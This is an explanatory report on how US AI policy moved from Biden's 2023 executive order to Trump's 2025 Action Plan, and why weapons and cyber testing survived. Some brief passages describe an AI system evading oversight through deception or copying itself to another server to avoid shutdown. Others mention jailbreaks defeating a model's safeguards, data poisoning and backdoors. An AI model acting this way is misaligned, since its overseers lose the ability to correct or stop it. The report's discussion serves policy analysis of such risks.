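# Why weapons and cyber risks stayed on the US government's AI agenda after the 2025 policy reversal

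## What the 2023 executive order covered and the testing it set up

The United States government tests some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This testing grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order also covered discrimination, working conditions, consumer protection and privacy. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration dropped the work on bias and civil rights and the work labeled "AI safety", but it continued testing for weapons and cyber risks under the heading of security.

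National security's appeal to both parties may be enough to explain why one part of the program outlasted the rest. Another possibility is that officials had learned to present AI risk as something that foreign rivals, above all China, create or exploit. Either explanation depends a good deal on how much weight the government already gave each kind of risk before 2025.

### Four kinds of risk

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse means using an AI model to obtain, design or make weapons of these kinds. For example, a person with no laboratory training might learn from a chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. Cyber misuse means using a model to find or exploit software flaws or to attack computer systems. A criminal gang might have a model search a hospital's software for an unknown weakness and write the code to break in.

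Present harms come from AI already in use and are usually unintended. For example, a hiring program may mark down applicants from one ethnic group because it learned from an employer's past decisions. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, doesn't require a malicious user either. A system might, for example, copy itself to another server before its operators shut it down.

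### The breadth of the order

All four risks appear in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, which fills 36 pages. In the opening paragraph Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation first, then harm to workers and to competition, and only then national security. Safety and security did come first among the order's eight guiding principles. Its main parts gave agencies work of very different kinds:

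- On weapons, the Department of Homeland Security had to assess how far AI could help people to make CBRN weapons. The White House science office had to draw up a scheme under which sellers of synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences.
- On cyber risks, the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess each year how AI might expose it to failure or attack. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had to try out AI for finding flaws in the government's own software.
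- The Commerce Department had to study ways of labeling AI-generated images, video and text.
- For workers, the Labor Department had to publish principles for employers, and to make clear that staff whose work AI monitors must still receive pay for all their hours.
- On civil rights, the Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail and predictive policing. The housing department had to issue guidance on software that screens tenants.
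- For patients, the health department had to set up a program to record clinical errors resulting from AI, including harm through bias.
- On privacy, the White House budget office had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.
- The budget office also had to set minimum practices for the government's own AI wherever it affects people's rights or safety, such as checks for discrimination and a human review of adverse decisions.

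The order also had sections on immigration, competition and research, but its legal force was uneven. Most of the provisions on present harms told federal agencies to write reports, plans or guidance. Biden could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to use powers they already had. Existing laws against discrimination and fraud still applied to AI, but the order added little to what they required of private companies. Most of the new duties on private companies were in the security section, and the most important ones applied to developers of large models.

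### The reporting duty

The duty attached to a new legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to have broad training data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order named three examples of such a risk:

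1. "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
3. allowing a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. The three dangers were examples rather than a complete list, but they show what Biden's officials had in mind. The officials treated loss of control as a security matter, along with weapons and hacking, and did not include discrimination among the examples.

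Because nobody can know for certain what a model will be able to do before it is trained, the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough links between them. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days.

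Developers had to tell the government their training plans, who held a model's weights (the parameters that make up the finished model), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Until the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on such tests, companies were to report any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

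Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to make sure American industry can supply the national defense. The law lets the government demand information from companies to study the industrial base. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in Federal Register (2024), its proposal for a permanent reporting rule, that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were building AI into their products. The government therefore needed to know whether suitable models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could tamper with them. It also had to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using the models to develop weapons. The choice of statute tied the order's strongest obligation to defense from the start, and it is hard to see how the same law could have supported a duty to report bias in hiring software.

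The bureau sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the order's 10²⁶ threshold for models but raised the networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. The bureau expected the rule to reach only a small number of well-resourced companies, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, but those that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

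### The AI Safety Institute

Company reports depend on the quality of the companies' own tests, and the government also wanted to run some tests itself. The order did not name an office for this, but two days after Biden signed it, Commerce announced one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute (AISI) would sit within NIST, evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for testing them. Its first remit was wide and included reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, according to a client note, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

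In May 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set the institute three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices and to support the institutions around it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also has her plan for an international network of such institutes. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in a consortium on AI safety that it had created. (The office has since changed its name. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

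None of this gave the institute power to make a company submit a model, so it depended on agreements. It reached the first two, with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give AISI access to its major new models before and after release, and AISI would suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart, UK AISI. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

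### Who tested for what

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) could test for many things, but it lacked the secret information that some tests require. A tester cannot judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear bomb design is correct without knowing the correct answer. In the United States, that knowledge belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), issued on 24 October 2024, divided the testing between AISI and NNSA on that basis.

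AISI became the main point of contact for developers and took charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. This testing covered cyber risks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", the memorandum's nearest term for loss of control. Within 180 days, AISI was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. NNSA took responsibility for nuclear and radiological risks and was to build facilities where it could test models against classified weapons information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, was to develop classified tests of a model's ability to speed up cyberattacks.

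No single agency was responsible for classified testing of chemical and biological risks. Lawfare's summary of the memorandum assigned that work to Homeland Security, but Biden's text required that department, the Energy Department and AISI to develop a roadmap together. The Energy Department was also to run a pilot project for the classified tests themselves. AISI's voluntary testing was to cover discrimination, privacy and free expression "as appropriate", but the list of dangers for the first two models did not mention them.

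Much of this work was still only planned when Biden left office. NSA and NNSA had 120 days, until late February 2025, to develop their testing, and AISI's 180-day deadline fell in April. The next administration would decide whether the agencies finished the work.

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce started at once. AISI announced it on 20 November 2024 and served as its chair (NIST, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members including the Defense Department and NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They would develop tests together and run joint exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. One stated aim was to "prevent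 adversaries from misusing American innovation", so AISI was already using the language of foreign rivalry before Trump returned. A national security taskforce would naturally leave out civil rights, but it gave AISI partners with laboratories, classified knowledge and a lasting interest in the work. Nothing in the memorandum gave rights-related testing comparable backers.

### The first joint tests

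The published tests of late 2024 followed the same pattern. US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported modest capabilities. The model solved 32.5% of AISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, it mostly scored well below human experts, though it sometimes beat them when given access to specialist software. AISI also tested the model's safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should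 refuse, and most of them worked.

In December the two institutes published a second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, covering cyber, biology, and software and AI development. Experts from NSA and three other federal bodies helped AISI with the cyber and biology parts. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed about as well as earlier models, though it was somewhat better at challenges involving cryptography. o1 solved 45% of the same 40 challenges. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

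Neither exercise had a domain for discrimination, privacy or any other present harm. They covered loss of control only indirectly, by testing whether a model could do an AI engineer's work. AISI's remit had included algorithmic discrimination in November 2023, but its main published tests a year later were about security and technical capability. So some of the narrowing that people associate with 2025 had already happened under Biden, at least in what the institute tested.

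The table shows the position in early January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on January 20, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. "Reporting" means the duty of large developers to give the Commerce Department the results of their own tests.

| Risk category | Responsible office | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | AISI for unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and AISI for planning classified ones | Testing voluntary; reporting on biological weapons binding |
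| Nuclear and radiological misuse | NNSA | Testing voluntary |
| Cyber misuse | AISI for unclassified tests; NSA for classified ones | Testing voluntary; reporting on software vulnerabilities binding |
| Loss of control | AISI | Testing voluntary; reporting on self-replication binding |
| Present harms | White House budget office for the government's own AI; Justice, Labor, housing and health departments in their fields | Binding on federal agencies; mostly guidance for private companies, on top of existing law |

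## The January 2025 revocation and what was dropped with it

Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions, so officials no longer have to finish the reports, plans and rules that it called for. But a president can't repeal an act of Congress this way, or take away powers that Congress gave an agency directly. Guidance and regulations that an agency has already issued stay in place until the agency withdraws them, and withdrawing a regulation usually requires giving public notice and inviting comments.

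When Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, several related measures stayed in place. Biden had used the order to amend a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that this emergency remained in effect. AISI also survived, because the order had never named it, and so did its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. More than a dozen companies had also promised the government in 2023 to red-team their models and share safety information, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). Those promises were voluntary and did not depend on the order. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks was based on a 2020 law, as the House Science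 Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains, though the White House later wanted some topics removed from it.

### The orders of 20 and 23 January

Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office as part of a bulk cancellation. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 Biden orders and memoranda. The AI order is the 59th, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and none concerned AI. He made no exceptions, so the AI order's sections on weapons and hacking ended along with its section on civil rights.

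The order set up two reviews. The heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council had to review everything agencies had done under the 78 items and rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda Trump should cancel. The October 2024 memorandum, which had divided the testing of AI models among AISI, NNSA and NSA, therefore went to security officials for review rather than to domestic policy staff.

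Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. The text of the order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Three White House officials (the science adviser, the new special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) had to review every action taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that might conflict with this policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant companies any available exemptions in the meantime. The officials also had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

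Trump didn't identify the policies he objected to, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet, was a little more specific, criticizing "onerous and unnecessary government control" and burdensome requirements for companies. Trump did not revoke everything Biden had done on AI. An order on building AI infrastructure, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office, stood until 23 July 2025, according to CounselStack.

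The standard for the review favored security work over work on bias. Officials could defend tests for biological weapons as serving national security, which Trump had named as a purpose of the policy. To defend guidance on biased tenant-screening software, they had to appeal to competitiveness or human flourishing, and the reviewers' instructions opened with an attack on ideological bias. But a national security purpose was not enough to save a measure. The reporting duty had one and was still dropped.

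### The end of compulsory reporting

Biden's strongest measure against weapons and cyber risks required large developers to report to the Commerce Department. It ended on the same day as the provisions on discrimination and workers. In a 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security based the requirement, which covered the results of weapons and cyber tests, on section 4.2(a) of Biden's order. Trump revoked the whole order, including section 4.2. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, concludes that the rescission "discontinued this approach". According to the report, everything that companies shared with the government about their models was voluntary by November 2025.

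The permanent rule never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed its call for comments on 11 October 2024, which left little time to finish the rule before the change of government. A proposed rule has no legal force, so the new administration could leave it alone, and it seems to have done so. In February 2026, an online tracker's copy of the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* still had no final rule paired with it. An automated tracker is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Egan and colleagues' account.

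Commerce could legally have sent AI developers a new survey the day after the revocation. It held its power to demand information under the Defense Production Act through Executive Order 13603, an older order that was not among the 78 that Trump revoked. Between 2018 and 2024, the government carried out 17 industry assessments under the same part of the act, according to Egan and colleagues. The option of a new survey became weaker on 30 September 2025, when the act expired, and Congress had not renewed it by the start of November.

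The administration's January documents don't mention the duty by name, so the reasons for dropping it are partly a matter of inference. The revocation was so broad that nobody may have considered the duty separately. Critics had also argued that Biden was stretching a defense law, which the Mercatus Center, a policy institute, describes as dating from the Cold War, to regulate private companies in peacetime. The White House's complaint about burdens on companies probably matters most, since few parts of the order placed a heavier burden on AI developers than this one. Later events support that reading. When Trump returned to the issue of frontier models in June 2026, he expanded voluntary oversight but stopped short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials had come to accept the government's interest in dangerous capabilities, but they still avoided compelling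 companies to cooperate.

Voluntary sharing has gaps. Egan and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the government early access to their main models. Google and xAI did not mention sharing models with the government in the documents they published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. One frontier developer was reportedly advised by lawyers not to work with the government on CBRN assessments because of the possible consequences for liability and regulation. A reporting duty would have overridden such advice, at least for tests the company had already run.

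### Paris, the institute and its partners

The word "safety" also fell out of favor in February. On the 11th, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In a line that Egan and colleagues quote, he warned that too much restriction "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

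Vance took foreign threats more seriously. He accused authoritarian governments of using AI to strengthen their armed forces, watch their citizens and spread propaganda abroad, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He also conceded that not every safety concern would be dropped. Officials could have concluded from the speech that a risk would get a better hearing if they presented it as a threat from a hostile state rather than as a question of safety.

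AISI was in a weak position by then. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left early in February, and Reuters reported that the American delegation to Paris would include none of the institute's staff. Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, many of them recent hires still on probation, who have little protection against dismissal. The planned cuts threatened AISI because it was barely a year old and had many such employees. But they are poor evidence of hostility to testing AI models, because they would also have hit NIST's semiconductor program, which nobody in the administration regarded as ideological.

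The clearest sign of what officials objected to was a revised research agreement that NIST sent in March to members of the AISI consortium, the outside companies, universities and nonprofits that worked with the institute. Will Knight of Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. NIST also removed references to labeling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

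The new wording repeats two of the three purposes in Executive Order 14179 almost word for word, which suggests that NIST staff were adapting to the January order. Of the deleted phrases, only "AI fairness" mainly concerns present harms. The institute had used the term "AI safety" for its testing of models for biological and cyber risks. Officials could drop the term without ending the testing, so researchers could infer little from the deletion about whether the testing would continue.

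### Rules for agencies and guidance for everyone else

Trump kept rules for the government's own use of AI but ordered changes to them. According to Government Technology, he gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which covered risk management, acquisition and governance. The office issued the replacements on 3 April 2025, about ten days late. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it.

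M-25-21 has a more enthusiastic tone than its predecessor but keeps many of the same requirements. It merges Biden's categories of rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum drops the separate requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

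The annual lists of agencies' AI systems also survived, on a different legal basis. *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (August 2024) based the duty to compile them on the Advancing American AI Act, Biden's order and M-24-10. The next edition, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), cites the same act, M-25-21 and an order on trustworthy AI from Trump's first term. Agencies must also report any waivers they grant from the minimum practices. A statute and Trump's own earlier policy thus helped a protection against present harms outlast the revocation, while a binding security measure did not survive.

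Guidance on civil rights and work fared worse. Most of it was advice to employers, landlords and other private bodies, so agencies could stop promoting it without repealing anything. In his first-day order, Trump also told every agency head to take immediate steps to end DEI work, and revoked a February 2023 order on racial equity in which Biden had asked agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. By the end of January, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, had removed its advice on AI in hiring from its website. That advice was older than Biden's AI order, so the retreat went beyond undoing that order.

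Trump went further on 23 April, ordering agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately hurts one group, even unintentionally. A typical example is a hiring program that has learned a bias from past decisions. The laws against discrimination remained, as did individuals' right to sue under many of them, and the revocation left wage law unchanged. But the federal government was no longer actively looking for these problems.

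### An export rule and a memorandum

In May the administration dropped another security measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had published in January 2025 under export-control law. The rule would have widened license requirements for advanced chips and added a control on AI model weights. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but before that date the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The bureau denounced Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies" but promised to keep American technology away from adversaries. It issued guidance the same day on Chinese-made Huawei chips and on the use of American chips to train Chinese models.

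Because this rule was final, a press release could stop its enforcement but not repeal it. A year later, on 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ruled on whether the law on notifying Congress of new rules applied to the rescission. The decision, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), describes the press release as announcing a planned rescission. As with the reporting duty, a security purpose failed to protect a rule that American companies disliked. In the export case, though, officials replaced the rule with narrower measures against China.

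The October 2024 memorandum lasted much longer, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026. The national security adviser's recommendations were due by 6 March 2025, and Trump made a second round of cancellations that month in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, but he left the memorandum in place. His administration therefore operated under Biden's division of testing work for more than sixteen months, at least formally.

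The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which announced the replacement, blamed Biden's text for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The new text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. They must buy from several suppliers and make sure no company can switch off or alter a system that troops depend on. The NSA and the intelligence agencies must write standard methods for testing such systems.

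The public text does not cover the danger that an outsider might use a commercial model to build a biological or nuclear weapon, and it is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses AISI. A classified annex may supply part of what is missing. Otherwise, the testing Biden had assigned now depended on other instructions, which the administration had issued since July 2025.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counted the replacement memorandum and an order on AI security from the same week as a move toward caution. EPIC has a point about the rules for the security agencies. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", which included a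 list of AI uses that these agencies had to avoid, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. Klare's reading better fits the demands for reliable and controllable systems, but those demands protect the government as a user of AI more than the public.

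## The new mandate: CAISI and the AI Action Plan

By late May 2025, the AI Safety Institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Two people told Axios that the administration would rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership within days. One of them had seen a draft press release that gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before.

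By the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, the planned name had also changed, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the word "safety" appears only where he refers to the institute by its old name. By contrast, his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had said a year earlier that "safety fosters innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. If Axios's sources were right, officials had settled most of the office's duties while "safety" was still in the title, and removed the word at the last moment.

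### Six duties for the renamed center

Lutnick said he was acting at Trump's direction and gave CAISI six duties. The table compares them with AISI's earlier work.

| CAISI's duties, June 2025 | AISI's earlier work | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidelines and testing standards under the heading of AI safety | Kept, with a narrower subject |
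| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | The same, with agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 | Kept |
| Compare American and adversary AI systems, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Not among AISI's three goals of May 2024 | New |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | Not among those goals either | New |
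| Develop and run tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | The TRAINS taskforce, with many of the same partners | Kept |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and secure US dominance of international standards | A planned network of safety institutes in allied countries | Replaced |

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Officials were probably still worried about nuclear and radiological weapons, though the list omits them. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already assigned those risks to NNSA, CAISI leads only unclassified tests, and the words "such as" leave the list open.

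Lutnick's omission of loss of control is harder to explain. Biden's memorandum had told AISI to test for "system autonomy", and Lutnick's list has nothing like it. He didn't define "demonstrable", and may have used it to separate dangers that testers can measure in existing models from predictions about future ones. But AISI had measured autonomy much as it measured hacking, by giving models practical tasks and counting how many they completed. Lutnick came closest to the subject when he asked CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems.

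Discrimination and privacy are also missing. AISI's first remit covered both, though its published tests did not. Lutnick didn't mention watermarks for distinguishing synthetic content from real content either. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* recalls that Elizabeth Kelly, then AISI's director, had stressed them in March 2024.

The office's foreign role changed the most. Raimondo had wanted allied governments to develop a shared science of testing, while Lutnick wanted CAISI to defend American companies against those governments' rules. CAISI could do both, but a British or European official would have reason to wonder whether an American colleague had come to discuss test methods or to argue against a regulation.

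Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This doesn't describe AISI well, since it relied on voluntary cooperation. The complaint better fits two measures that the administration had already dropped, Biden's reporting requirement and his export rule. In the same statement, Lutnick promised that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national security standards". So he accepted national security as a reason to test models but distrusted it as a reason to regulate companies.

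### Weapons and hacking in the Action Plan

The AI Action Plan followed seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Trump had told the holders of these posts in January to produce it. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the free-market think tank R Street, counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan. The plan consists of recommendations to agencies and has no legal force of its own. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that its value would depend on how the agencies carried out the recommendations.

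The full text, archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section on national security risks in frontier models. In it, officials warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of CBRN weapons or explosives (CBRNE). This made nuclear and radiological risks, which Lutnick had not listed, part of the center's work again. CAISI would lead the tests in partnership with developers and with help from agencies that had relevant expertise. It would also check adversaries' AI systems used in American businesses and infrastructure for backdoors and foreign influence. The officials wanted agencies to hire leading AI researchers and keep the tests up to date.

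The AI Action Plan justifies testing American models as a way for the government to learn what it may have to defend against. The United States leads in AI, so its models will probably acquire dangerous abilities before its rivals' models do, which makes the American models "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". The main passage on testing them for weapons risks is in the part of the plan on international diplomacy and security, along with export controls and Chinese influence in the United Nations, rather than in the part on domestic innovation.

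Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), welcomed this argument in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a copy of the plan with comments from the center's staff. He saw the tests as a way to anticipate the future security landscape as well as to check the models. But early warning is a weak reason for making a model safer. If the purpose is to learn what China may have next year, the government needs only the test results, and the developer can release the model unchanged. Under its 2024 agreements, AISI was to suggest safety improvements to the companies, but the plan's section on testing includes no step for a developer to take after a bad result.

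The officials gave a broader reason in the plan's introduction, which CNAS also reproduces. They wanted to prevent "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Neither kind of threat has to involve a foreign government. A malicious actor, for example, could be an American acting alone.

The biosecurity section depends even less on foreign rivals. The officials wrote that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens. Under their proposal, research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy made-to-order DNA and other nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The government had previously accepted voluntary assurances but would now enforce the requirement, and suppliers would share data on suspicious customers. CAISI and the security agencies would again build and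 update tests of AI models.

That section does not mention China, and Sam Howell of CNAS thought it should. She urged the administration to monitor Chinese work on AI and biotechnology, including possible weapons. The omission shows that the officials could justify action on bioweapons without naming an adversary. They were also willing to impose a requirement on federally funded scientists, though testing would remain voluntary for AI developers.

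The plan covers both the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and attempts to corrupt or steal AI systems themselves. One way to corrupt a system is "data poisoning", which means planting false examples in the data a model learns from. With help from CAISI, Homeland Security would set up a center for operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure to share warnings. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST would write standards for high-security data centers. R Street described cybersecurity as a foundation of all three parts of the plan. It is prominent because companies that sell AI want protection from hackers as much as the government does.

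### Research on controlling AI systems

Loss of control did not return to the list of risks for testing, but some of the research on it did. The officials conceded that even experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. They recommended a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), control (keeping a system within its operators' limits), and adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to mislead them).

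The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology, would run the program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The three subjects would also have priority in the government's next strategic plan for AI research. CAISI, several departments and academic partners would organize a competition for university researchers to find faults in AI systems.

Before 2025, many people working on these subjects would have called them AI safety. The plan justifies them on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and "other applications where lives are at stake". Better interpretability would help both a commander who can't trust a targeting system and a citizen who fears a system that deceives its developers. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, listed this part of the plan among its ten most promising.

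The military justification is weakest for dangers that two rival countries share. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien made this point in *IAPS Researchers React*, a collection of staff comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group. They argued that the plan's focus on winning a race plays down the risk of powerful systems operating outside anyone's control. America and China might need to agree on common limits, such as keeping models' written reasoning in human language so that people can check it. The plan does not propose such an agreement, and it treats control mainly as a technical obstacle to using AI.

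### Chinese propaganda, the risk framework and "woke AI"

In a section on free speech, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI one more task. CAISI would study frontier models from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate. It would check, for example, whether a model avoids questions about Tiananmen Square or repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Michael Depp of CNAS called the task a great first step and wanted the government to support groups that retrain Chinese models to remove the censorship.

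Earlier in the same section, the officials told NIST to remove every mention of misinformation, climate change and DEI from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. More than 240 organizations contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

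Together, the two instructions are the clearest example of the adversary framing. The officials removed misinformation from the general guidance and ordered a study of one foreign source of it, although a model that gives users slanted or false information about politics can do similar damage wherever its developer is based. They could reply that state censorship is different from an American company's mistakes, and that "misinformation" had become a pretext for policing speech. That is a serious distinction, but it concerns who is responsible for the information and has little to do with how it affects users.

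The instruction to NIST does not call for removing fairness or harmful bias from the framework. According to AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the framework defines trustworthy AI partly as fair, "with managed harmful bias". NIST could delete every reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and still advise an employer to check whether hiring software rejects older applicants. It is unclear whether NIST will do so. In late August 2026, more than a year after the plan, its website still described the revised version as in progress.

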